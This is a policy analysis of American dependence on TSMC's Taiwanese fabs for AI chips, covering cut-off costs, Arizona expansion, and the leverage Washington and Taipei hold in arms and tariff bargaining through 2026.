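The highest figures are for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, but they are more assertions than measurements. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Chandran (2026), in *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it*, that TSMC makes 99 percent of the chips used to train frontier models, but he gave no definition or data. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, said that every leading AI chip runs through TSMC's factories, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the claim, told investors much the same in July. TSMC probably does make nearly all the accelerators that American companies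 buy, since it makes the chips of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

AI companies need ordinary central processors from TSMC as well as accelerators. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were raising demand for central processors. Almost all the companies that design these processors are TSMC customers.

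Most AI chips do not use TSMC's newest node. TrendForce found that orders for AI servers had filled TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that 2 nm chips brought in only 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 33 percent for 3 nm and 28 percent for the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm. A rival could therefore make useful AI chips with processes TSMC introduced several years ago, but it would need to make enormous numbers of them.

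### What a cut-off would cost

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies could get no chips from Taiwan. According to Mickle, who reviewed the confidential report, McKinsey estimated that American output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, twice as much as in the 2008 recession. It estimated that China's output would fall by about 16 percent.

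A 2026 Bloomberg analysis estimated a much smaller American loss, a little over 3 percent of annual GDP, and a 60 percent fall in world production of complex electronics, according to Главком's *Чи готовий Трамп пожертвувати Тайванем заради угоди з Китаєм?*, a Ukrainian news report. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, 3 percent is about $900 billion and 11 percent is $3.3 trillion.

The later estimate is lower, although American growth now depends more on AI chips than it did in 2022, so the gap probably comes from method. Mickle and Главком report the results but few of the assumptions, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most likely difference is how much damage to other industries each analysis counts. A carmaker that lacks one $5 chip cannot finish a $40,000 car. An economist who counts the whole car as lost will get a far larger total than one who assumes that the carmaker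 finds another chip or sells the car a year later.

McKinsey's study looks closer to the first approach. It estimated that Taiwan enabled roughly $10 trillion of the world's output, and it covered memory chips for cars as well as processors for phones and AI. The two analyses may also assume cut-offs of different lengths. Biden administration officials encouraged the 2022 study while they were seeking about $50 billion in chip subsidies, so they had some reason to welcome a large number. But even the lower estimate amounts to a severe recession. Both figures are separate from the cost of a war over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics puts at more than $10 trillion worldwide.

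The 2022 report found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. Stocks of AI accelerators are probably smaller now. Wei told investors in July that supply fell far short of demand, and that TSMC checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips do not sit in storage. TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June, but much of this is presumably unfinished wafers in Taiwan, which a blockade would trap.

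AI companies have one advantage over carmakers, because they keep their chips and can run them for years, whereas carmakers sell theirs inside cars. If supply were cut off, existing data centres would keep working, but American computing power would stop growing and then shrink slowly as chips failed. Developers would have to accept longer training runs or smaller models than they had planned. Nvidia, which depends on selling new chips, would be in trouble much sooner.

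### The Arizona fabs and the N-2 rule

TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4 nm chips. It began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024 (Focus Taiwan, 2026) and was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, said in April that its yields were similar to those in Taiwan (정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*). The fab produced Nvidia's first American-made AI chip in October 2025.

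The second fab will make 3 nm chips. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that construction was finished, equipment was being installed, and production would start in the third quarter of 2027 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC originally planned to open the fab in 2028.

Chen reports that the third fab should receive its equipment in September 2027 and that in July workers were preparing the site for a fourth. TSMC plans to make 2 nm and A16 chips in Arizona by 2030, according to CNBC. A16 is a refinement of 2 nm that delivers power through the back of the chip. The second fab needs about three quarters to go from first equipment to production. At the same pace, the third could start production in mid-2028, though a newer process may take longer.

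TSMC's plans beyond that are vague. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for at least four more fabs and packaging plants, but Wei said he had no firm schedule. By October TSMC was also considering a site in Texas and discussing the use of Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such plant itself.

TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Its plants outside Taiwan could make up about 20 percent of its total capacity by 2028, and the United States could have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. These projections come from Taiwan's Commercial Times, as reported in Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026).

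Cost held the American fabs back for years. Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more, and TSMC's customers did not want to pay the difference. TSMC can afford to absorb some of the extra cost. Its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects its foreign fabs to lower its margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later.

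Taiwan's government also has an N-2 rule, which requires TSMC's fabs abroad to stay at least two generations behind those at home. CNBC describes this as a limit that the authorities impose. Mickle calls it an unofficial rule that TSMC must put its most advanced technology in Taiwan first, which is a weaker requirement.

Arizona complies with the stricter version of the rule today. TSMC began 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025, so 3 nm is one generation behind and the 5 nm family, which Arizona makes, is two. The planned schedule is harder to reconcile with the rule, because when Arizona starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will have to be making chips two generations newer. It will meet that requirement only if A16 is in production by then and officials count it as a separate generation, since TSMC's next full node, A14, is not due in volume until 2028. Otherwise, Arizona could keep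 to the schedule only if officials relaxed the rule under pressure from TSMC's American customers.

Scrapping the rule would not immediately bring the newest node to Arizona. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told CNBC that introducing a new process requires researchers and the fab to work very closely together, with hundreds of engineers travelling between sites in Taiwan. TSMC would therefore want to start new nodes near its laboratories even without the rule. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the resulting gap between Taiwan and Arizona at four to five years.

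For an AI developer, using an older node mostly means a higher electricity bill. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2 nm chips at the same speed. A data centre full of 2 nm chips would draw about 33 to 43 percent more power for the same work (1 ÷ 0.75 and 1 ÷ 0.70). That would be a real disadvantage for a company competing with others that have newer chips, but a much smaller one than having no new chips.

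### Packaging and engineers

Many processors made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, as Nvidia's first American-made AI chip did. AI chips are usually packaged with TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method, which TSMC plans to offer in Arizona by 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, aims to finish a plant there by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. Before then, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up many AI chips with processors made in Arizona.

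Packaging capacity is scarce even in peacetime. In July Wei said that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and that he welcomed alternatives such as Intel's EMIB-T. By October he was again stressing that customers preferred CoWoS, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If Intel's method works at scale, American-made processors could avoid being packaged in Taiwan even before TSMC's Arizona packaging plant opens.

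Skilled workers are harder to replace. William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that no other place could reproduce Taiwan's supply of engineers at the same scale. He blames the delays in Arizona partly on a lack of trained staff. TSMC has become faster at building abroad with practice, though. The first Arizona fab took up to three years to build, and Hartware reports that the company has since cut the time for setting up a foreign fab from about six quarters to four or five.

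But the people who develop new processes remain in Taiwan. If a war or blockade cut Arizona off from them, its fabs could probably keep running their existing processes, at least for a while, but would struggle to solve unfamiliar problems or introduce the next node. It is therefore too optimistic to count Arizona's output as fully independent of Taiwan.

### Samsung and Intel

Only Samsung and Intel could plausibly replace TSMC as a supplier of leading-edge chips to American customers. Judged by production dates, both are close to TSMC. Samsung began shipping new 2 nm products in the last quarter of 2025, the same quarter TSMC started volume production at that node. Intel had its comparable 18A process in mass production in Arizona by that autumn, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

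Samsung and Intel are far behind TSMC in volume. Samsung's foundry business had sales of $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a twelfth of TSMC's $40.2 billion. It was also still trying to raise the yield of its 2 nm process, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). Intel was not on TrendForce's list of the ten largest foundries for the last quarter of 2025, when the smallest had sales of $370 million. Intel has large fabs but uses them mostly to make its own products.

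Finding customers has been the harder problem for both Samsung and Intel. Samsung pledged $45 billion for two fabs in Taylor, Texas, and had no buyer for their chips until Tesla signed up in July 2025. Intel's prospects improved after the US government took a 10 percent stake that summer. Nvidia then invested $5 billion in Intel and agreed to work with it on AI chips, and Apple's engineers began evaluating its manufacturing. By early 2026, though, Intel was still describing early feedback from potential customers, far short of mass orders for AI accelerators.

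Wei argues that changing foundries takes about five years. A customer has to learn the new process, run test chips, adapt its design and wait for the foundry to build up capacity. Wei has an interest in saying this, but his customers have behaved as though he were right. In July 2023 the director of the CIA and the director of national intelligence warned the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move against Taiwan in 2027. The companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips.

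Price is another explanation. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives expect a crisis to hurt their competitors just as badly, so none of them wants to be the first to pay for safety. If that is the main reason, a government could speed up the change by making every company pay at once. The Trump administration has tried to do this with tariff threats, but engineers would still need years to move the designs.

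### How much American plants could supply

A rough calculation, limited to TSMC's plants, shows how much of American demand for AI chips the stated plans would meet. It rests on three simplifying assumptions: American buyers take three-quarters of TSMC's AI chips, each site devotes the same share of its relevant capacity to AI chips, and American buyers get everything the American plants make. The share of American demand that those plants can meet is then their share of TSMC's relevant capacity divided by 0.75.

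The 2026 estimate is based on an assumption, not a reported figure, that Arizona makes 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's 5 nm-family chips. The two families that AI chips mostly use bring in 61 percent of TSMC's revenue. The 5 nm family brings in 28 percent, which is 46 percent of the two families' combined revenue, so Arizona's share of that combined total is about 5 to 9 percent. For 2028, the upper limit is the 20 percent projected for all plants outside Taiwan, since some of those plants are in Japan and Germany. The cautious lower figure is half that. The 2030 estimate uses the projected 30 percent of capacity at 2 nm and below.

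| Year | American share of TSMC's relevant capacity | Share of American demand for AI processors met | Advanced packaging in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5–9% | 6–12% | Little |
| 2028 | 10–20% | 13–27% | Amkor's plant starting up |
| 2030 | 30% | 40% | Amkor's plant and TSMC's first, if both are on time |

The third column counts processors before packaging, so the share of AI chips that American plants could finish is lower, and in 2026 it is close to zero. The figures also treat TSMC's present output as equal to demand, although customers want more than they can get. Successful Intel or Samsung fabs would raise the figures. If American buyers took all of TSMC's AI chips, the 2030 figure would fall to 30 percent.

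The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. On these assumptions, TSMC's American plants would reach that level for AI processors a year or two late, and only if nothing slipped. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has also described the goal as moving 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States, a much larger undertaking. Taiwan's government says moving 40 percent of capacity is impossible. The industry association SEMI expects that even after $200 billion of spending on American chip plants, the United States will have only about 10 percent of the world's chip production of all kinds in 2030, much the same as in 2020.

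In an emergency, the US government could direct the American fabs to prioritize AI chips. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brings in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, and phones bring in most of the rest. If the American fabs have a similar mix, giving all their capacity to AI could increase their output of AI chips by nearly half, which would raise the 2030 figure from 40 to about 59 percent. Makers of phones and cars would then face even worse shortages.

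### How quickly the dependence could fall

In Keohane and Nye's terms, American sensitivity to a cut-off is high and will stay high for the rest of the decade. No policy adopted after the cut-off could produce a new leading-edge fab before chip stocks ran out.

The trend in vulnerability, the harm that would remain after adjusting, is more favourable to Washington. Suppose that American demand for AI chips doubles between 2026 and 2030, which is cautious given that TSMC expects its total sales to grow by about 44 percent in 2026 alone. If today's demand is 100 units, American plants supply between 6 and 12 of them, and the rest come from abroad, almost all from Taiwan. In 2030 American plants would supply 80 units out of 200, and 120 would come from abroad. The United States would then import more than it does today, but if the imports stopped, it would still have four-fifths of today's supply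 of processors, compared with about a tenth if they stopped now.

This assumes that TSMC keeps to its plans, that packaging arrives on time and that the Arizona fabs can run without Taiwan's engineers. Kundojjala expects Taiwan's chip industry to protect the island strongly through the end of the decade. Bloomberg's analysts think it will take at least ten years to displace Taiwan as the world's centre of chip production. The United States could become less vulnerable without displacing Taiwan if it had enough fabs and packaging plants to keep its most important users supplied while it built more. It could have a modest version of that by about 2030, but it has very little to fall back on until at least 2028, when the first large packaging plant is due to open in Arizona.

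## What Washington can still threaten Taiwan with

American officials can delay weapons, weaken their statements on Taiwan's status, withhold the tools and software that its fabs need, restrict its sales to American customers, or end American protection. Many American threats in the 1970s relied on Taiwan's need for reactor fuel, but such threats would have little force now because Taiwan shut its last working reactor in May 2025.

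An ideal threat would hurt Taiwan badly, do little harm to the United States and take effect quickly. None of the available threats does all three. The ratings below are judgements.

| Threat | What Taiwan would lose | How soon | Cost to the United States | Would Taipei believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay arms sales | Future air defences | Years | Very low | Yes |
| Weaken diplomatic wording | Some deterrence and investor confidence | Days | Low at first | Yes |
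| Withhold all chip tools, parts and software | Most leading-edge production | Weeks to a year | Possibly a severe recession | Hardly |
| Stop American orders for chips | About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue | Weeks to months | Possibly a severe recession | Hardly |
| Tax Taiwan's other exports | Sales by smaller manufacturers | Months | Low | Yes |
| End protection | Possibly its self-government | Days to years | Possibly most of its leading-edge chips | Disputed |

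### The $14 billion arms package

After President Donald Trump approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, China held live-fire drills around the island. A second package, worth $14 billion, was to follow. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and an air defence radar, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*.

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026. Fox News asked Trump afterwards whether he would approve the arms package, which had been waiting for months. "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China," he replied, calling it "a very good negotiating chip". Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) notes that he did not say what he wanted in exchange. He had been pushing Beijing to buy more American goods and to put pressure on Iran.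 A week after the summit, Taiwan's government said that Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026).

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the arms sale was under review, not "paused" (Taipei Times, *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’*, 2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, said he expected Trump to submit the package to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026). Trump had still not done so when Xi came to Washington in late September.

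Shortly before that visit, an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that Trump had considered holding the package until late 2028 or January 2029, when his term ends. Officials and politicians who favour a harder line on China strongly resisted the idea (楊, 2026, *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理*). After the visit, the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said the two leaders were still discussing future sales to Taiwan, and that Trump had once asked Xi whether he would like to buy American weapons too (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Trump disputed the remark, then mused that selling arms to Beijing might be a good idea. The State Department pointed out that American law forbids such sales.

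The offer to Xi came to nothing, but the discussions about Taiwan's weapons were a real change. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi warned of "great turbulence" if the United States mishandled Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expected no announcement on the package for at least another month, perhaps not until after the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. Trump and Xi were due to meet there for the fourth time in 2026. In early December, before that meeting, Trump had neither approved nor cancelled the package.

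ABC News reports that Congress approved the package in January, but in May a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Trump to notify Congress formally, which starts the official review. Congress can block a sale after that notification but does not have to vote for it, so ABC News probably means that the relevant committees had cleared the package informally. Either way, lawmakers have been unable to make Trump act. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said in November that the timing was up to Trump and that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would not affect it.

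### Why the delay gives little leverage over Taiwan

The administration and its allies have offered other reasons for the delay. In September Rubio said that much of it came from balancing foreign orders against America's own industrial capacity and defence needs. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, blamed events in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*. Patriot missiles are scarce, but that explains slow deliveries better than the lack of approval, since approval would only give Taiwan a place in the queue. Trump's own explanation, that the sale depends on China, fits the timing better.

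Whatever the reason for it, the delay does the United States very little harm and harms Taiwan slowly. The United States approved the sale of 66 F-16V fighters to Taiwan in 2019, and Taiwan waited more than six years for the first of them. A six-month delay to a new order will therefore weaken Taiwan mainly in the 2030s, unless the order is for missiles that Washington would have sent from existing stocks. Repeated delays would do more harm.

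So Taipei has good reason to believe a threat to delay arms. But Trump has tied this delay to Beijing's conduct, and Washington has not asked Taiwan for anything that would get the missiles released. If American officials offered the package to Taipei in exchange for, say, a limit on chip output, they could no longer offer to withhold it in exchange for Chinese purchases of soybeans.

American officials could also hurt Taiwan by changing what they say about its independence. Washington says it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, and Xi wants it to say it "opposes" independence. The change would be quick and require no direct spending, but it would suggest to Beijing and to investors that American support was weakening. According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump used the old wording. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that Taiwan's share prices still fell 4.4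 percent that day, though worries about Nvidia and new chip restrictions could explain the fall just as well.

Beijing also wants to bargain over the wording, as it does over arms delays. Washington would also find it hard to apply this pressure gradually. If an American president said "opposes" and later took it back, Taiwan would gain little from the retraction, because Beijing would quote the first statement for decades.

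### Tools, parts and software

TSMC cannot make leading-edge chips without American suppliers. Applied Materials makes machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers, Lam Research specialises in etching machines, and KLA makes equipment that finds defects. ASML is Dutch, but it builds the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate chip-design software. The Commerce Department could require licences for all these exports to Taiwan, and it could use the foreign direct product rule to control some goods made elsewhere.

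The Commerce Department can restrict sales of chip-design software within days. In May 2025 it told the main design-software companies that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. A similar order against Taiwan would have little effect on chips already in production, because their designs are finished. It would first hurt Taiwanese chip designers, then TSMC's work on its next node. TSMC needs the software to prepare new processes and to help customers adapt their designs.

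Service and spare parts matter sooner. The plasma in an etching machine eats away at parts of the chamber, so technicians have to replace some of them every few weeks. Pumps, valves and lasers last longer but also wear out. TSMC's engineers can often correct a machine that drifts out of tolerance, but they rely on the manufacturer for harder faults and most replacement parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not run the fabs, because they needed a constant connection to suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

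No public figure shows how long TSMC could manage without that connection, which would depend on its stock of parts and its weakest group of machines. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months, and a shortage of one essential kind of machine limits the output of the whole fab. As an illustration with invented rates, if TSMC lost 5 percent of its machines of every kind each month, it would still have 74 percent of its capacity after six months (0.95^6) and 54 percent after a year. If it lost 15 percent of one essential kind each month, the whole fab would be down to 38 percent after six months and 14 percent after a year. An average loss rate across all machines can therefore overstate the remaining capacity. TSMC would also scrap more wafers as its machines drifted out of calibration.

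Two Chinese chipmakers that lost American support fared very differently. In October 2018 the United States barred American suppliers from selling to Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that was preparing to make memory chips. American engineers left, and its plans for mass production collapsed within months. American toolmakers also withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory in October 2022, but it kept producing. Yangtze Memory had a working factory, stocks of parts and Chinese suppliers to turn to, whereas Jinhua was still setting up. TSMC has better engineers than either, but its newest processes leave less room for error, and it has few alternative suppliers outside Japan. A reasonable guess is that its output would begin to suffer within weeks of a similar cutoff and fall severely within a year.

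Cutting Taiwan off completely from American chipmaking tools would devastate it, but would also stop the supply of chips to Nvidia, Apple and AMD and deprive the American toolmakers of one of their largest markets. A threat to do so is therefore hard to believe.

The United States can more plausibly withhold tools from fabs whose chips it needs least. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew TSMC's standing permission to import American equipment for its fab in Nanjing, China, then granted a one-year licence. The fab makes older chips, and closing it would noticeably affect few American AI companies.

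Officials could similarly delay machines for a new fab in Taiwan while leaving existing fabs alone. TSMC would lose growth but not current sales, and it might build more in Arizona instead, which Washington would welcome. This threat is believable, but carrying it out would still hurt American companies, which already want more chips than TSMC can make. A new fab in Arizona would take years to replace the delayed one in Taiwan.

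### Three-quarters of TSMC's revenue

TSMC's quarterly reports show that customers based in North America provided about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025, up from 70 percent in 2024. If the share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, they provided about $30 billion of TSMC's $40 billion in revenue. No other region could replace them. American export controls keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for customers in China, the obvious alternative market.

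TSMC counts revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, not by where the chips go. Many of Nvidia's processors stay in Taiwan for packaging and then go to server factories in several countries. A tax on chips entering the United States would therefore miss some of this trade or apply only when the finished servers arrived. The government would have to forbid American companies from placing orders to threaten the full three-quarters of revenue.

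Such a ban would affect TSMC within weeks, as customers stopped ordering, although wafers already in the fab would take another few months to finish. It would also leave American companies without the chips. They have almost nowhere else to buy them before the end of the decade, so they lack the leverage that such large customers would have in most trade disputes. Their size makes TSMC vulnerable only if demand for AI falls. If spending on data centres collapsed, TSMC's other customers could not fill its fabs, and American threats to buy less would become much more credible.

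The rest of Taiwan's trade is easier to threaten because the United States can buy machine tools, bicycles and plastics from many countries. In late November 2026 the administration proposed new tariffs on Taiwan and 13 other trading partners, including the European Union, according to Jauns.lv's *Vēsturiskais" samits nemaz neizrādījās tik "vēsturisks*. Tariffs like these would hurt companies that are far smaller than TSMC but employ many voters. A Taiwanese government might give way on a modest demand to protect them, but it probably would not give up control of its most important industry.

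### How China's claim changes the threat of abandonment

A country can usually stop protecting another and still trade with it. If the United States abandoned the Netherlands, for example, it could still buy machines from ASML. The Dutch would be less safe, but no neighbour claims their country or is preparing to seize it.

Taiwan is different because China claims the island itself, with the fabs on it. American protection is one of the main things that keep Beijing from acting on that claim. If Washington withdrew its protection, the fabs could come to harm in several ways. China might invade, and fighting, sabotage or power cuts could ruin them. It might blockade the island, stopping chips from leaving and fuel and chemicals from arriving. Taiwan's government might also decide it could not hold out alone and settle with Beijing on the best terms it could get.

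A settlement would leave the fabs intact and so do the least harm to the world economy, but it might not be the least harmful outcome for Washington. Beijing could then influence who received the chips. The United States could respond by withholding tools and parts, but production would decline and American companies would lose their supply along with everyone else. This would be a particularly bad result for a government that wanted to limit AI, because by threatening Taiwan over the chip supply it would have given its main rival influence over that supply.

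In the 1970s, an American withdrawal would have put no essential supply at risk. Today, Bloomberg and McKinsey estimates put the cost to the American economy of losing Taiwan's chips between $900 billion and $3.3 trillion. If ending American protection raised the chance of that loss by only 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $90 billion to $330 billion. Even the lower figure is more than six times the value of the held arms package, and it leaves out the cost of a war. A president would have to want something from Taiwan very badly to take that risk.

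Washington could try to make the threat more believable by taking smaller steps. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a country can threaten to raise the risk of a disaster even when nobody would believe that it would cause the disaster deliberately. American officials could cancel training, reduce naval patrols or say less about defending the island, and each step would make a Chinese attack slightly more likely. But in Schelling's cases the two bargaining sides share the danger and can usually back away from it together. Here a third government, in Beijing, decides whether the disaster happens, and it might attack just as Taipei was giving in.

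### A president who might trade Taiwan

All this assumes that an American president weighs the loss of Taiwan's fabs heavily, and Trump may not. He has discussed Taiwan's weapons with Xi as one item in a wider bargain, and he repeatedly says that Taiwan "stole" its chip industry from the United States. He told Fox News in May that he would like everyone making chips in Taiwan to come to America. If they did, the United States would lose much less by abandoning the island. He was due to speak at the groundbreaking of another TSMC fab in Arizona on 4 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Heads to Arizona this Week for a High-Stakes Expansion* (2026).

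A threat can be more believable when the leader making it seems not to care about the consequences. Taiwanese officials who would have dismissed a threat of abandonment from another president might take one from Trump seriously. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said after the May interview that one of the island's "nightmare scenarios" was to be bargained over in talks it should be part of.

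Trump is probably not as indifferent to the fabs as he sometimes sounds, because his economic policy depends on AI companies that would have no new chips without Taiwan. He also approved the largest arms package in Taiwan's history in December 2025, and his administration has not adopted the "opposes" wording that Beijing wants. On 1 December 2026 the State Department called peace in the Taiwan Strait "critical to US security and economic interests", according to The Straits Times' *US says Taiwan must be able to exercise its democracy*.

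But the threat may still fail even if Taipei fully believes that Trump might abandon it. The rule that a threat works when p × L > C assumes that Taiwan is safe if it complies. If Taiwan could lose American protection either way, the threat's effect depends on how much compliance reduces that risk. Let r be the chance of abandonment if Taiwan refuses and s the chance if it complies. The threat then works only when (r − s) × L > C.

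Suppose that Taiwan would lose 100 units if abandoned and 10 if it complied. Under a president whom Taipei trusts, r might be 5 percent and s zero. Refusing would add only 5 units of expected loss, so Taiwan would refuse. Under a president who seems willing to trade Taiwan away, r might rise to 40 percent. Taiwan would comply if doing so cut the risk to 20 percent, which would reduce its expected loss from abandonment by 20 units, but not if it cut the risk only to 35 percent, which would reduce that loss by 5. Trump's remarks have probably raised both r and s. When he says the weapons depend on China, he gives Taipei little reason to think its own conduct would make much difference.

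Gerzhoy describes the same problem in a theory of alliance coercion, and Taiwan already faced it in the 1970s. A client state with this problem has reason to look for other protection. Taiwan could arm itself faster, seek terms with Beijing or make itself harder to abandon. Ryan Hass, a former National Security Council official now at the Brookings Institution, told Bloomberg that Trump's uncertainty was helping Beijing persuade the Taiwanese that they were alone.

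So far they have not responded by turning to Beijing. In local elections on 28 November 2026, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects China's claim, doubled the number of cities and counties it controls. Local issues decide many of those races, so the result is weak evidence about foreign policy. Chen's remarks that month are better evidence. Asked about the coming Trump–Xi meetings, he said Taiwan was "structurally important" and stood in the middle of the AI revolution. A government that counts on its chip industry for protection will be especially reluctant to accept American demands that would move or shrink it.

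Washington could recover some leverage by rewarding Taiwan for compliance. Hass expects further arms sales during Trump's term, possibly in smaller packages after the G20 summit, and Chen has said the $14 billion package could also come in parts. The United States could then release weapons in stages as Taiwan met agreed conditions, and each delivery would show that compliance brought some protection. Trump would first have to stop making those deliveries depend on Beijing.

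## What Taiwan's chip position has won it in bargaining

The tariff negotiations of 2025 and 2026 tested how much Taiwan could get from the United States, which protects it and needs its chips. President Trump wanted a smaller trade deficit and more chip factories in the United States. Taiwan's government wanted low tariffs and refused to give up its most advanced technology. If the chips gave Taiwan strong bargaining power, it should have won better terms than countries with nothing comparable to sell.

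### The first pledge and the first tariff

TSMC made an offer before Taiwan's government did. On 3 March 2025, TSMC's C.C. Wei announced alongside Trump that the company would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, on top of the $65 billion it had already promised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* attributes the larger pledge mostly to the threat of tariffs. Trump gave the same explanation in April, saying he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100 percent if it did not build in the United States. The Diplomat's *The Case for a Taiwan-US Semiconductor Agreement* (2025) argues that Taiwan was relying too heavily on a single firm in these dealings and needed an agreement between the two governments.

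The pledge did not spare Taiwan's other exporters from new tariffs. On 2 April Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world and set Taiwan's rate at 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Japan and 20 percent for the European Union. American officials divided each country's trade surplus with the United States by its exports to the United States and halved the result, rather than basing the rates on other countries' tariffs as the name implied. By American figures, Taiwan had a surplus of about $74 billion on exports of about $116 billion in 2024, which gives 64 percent and a tariff of 32 percent.

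Chips and servers made up much of that surplus, but Trump exempted chips from the tariff immediately and computers and servers within ten days. Taiwan's AI hardware sales therefore raised the tariff on its machine tools and bicycles, while the hardware itself entered duty-free. The exemption shows how much American companies needed these goods. But Taipei did not have to bargain for it, and it covered chips from other countries too.

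Trump suspended the higher rates after a week and charged most countries 10 percent while they negotiated. In August he set Taiwan's rate at 20 percent. Japan, South Korea and the European Union had already negotiated 15 percent, so Taiwan, the world's main supplier of AI chips, faced higher tariffs than these competitors on all its other exports.

### Half the chips for a guarantee

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told American media that Taiwan and the United States should split chip production "50-50", according to SpaceDaily. He suggested that Taiwan was considering this in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee". Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) reports that Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, denied that Taiwan had any such plan.

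Lutnick seems to have meant that American plants should make half of the chips Americans use, which is less than half of Taiwan's output. American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so half of their purchases would be about 38 percent of its sales.

Either version would have been risky for Taiwan, which would have had to move the fabs over many years and then rely on a guarantee from a country that needed it less each year. But there is also a military argument for the move. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States does not want a shortage of chips for its weapons to prevent it from fighting over Taiwan. American fabs would make it easier for the United States to defend the island but give it less reason to do so. Nobody can know in advance which effect would matter more to a president in a crisis. Lutnick published no draft of a guarantee, and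 the American summaries of the 2026 agreements do not mention one.

### The agreements of January and February 2026

On 15 January 2026, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which have stood in for embassies since 1979, signed a memorandum of understanding on investment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit for companies that follow. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20.

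Taiwan's chips did not get it a lower general rate than Japan or South Korea. Japan had promised $550 billion for the same rate and South Korea $350 billion. Both have much larger economies than Taiwan, whose $250 billion was roughly a quarter of its annual output. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Taiwan's figure consists of company investments, which can earn a profit and some of which TSMC might have made anyway.

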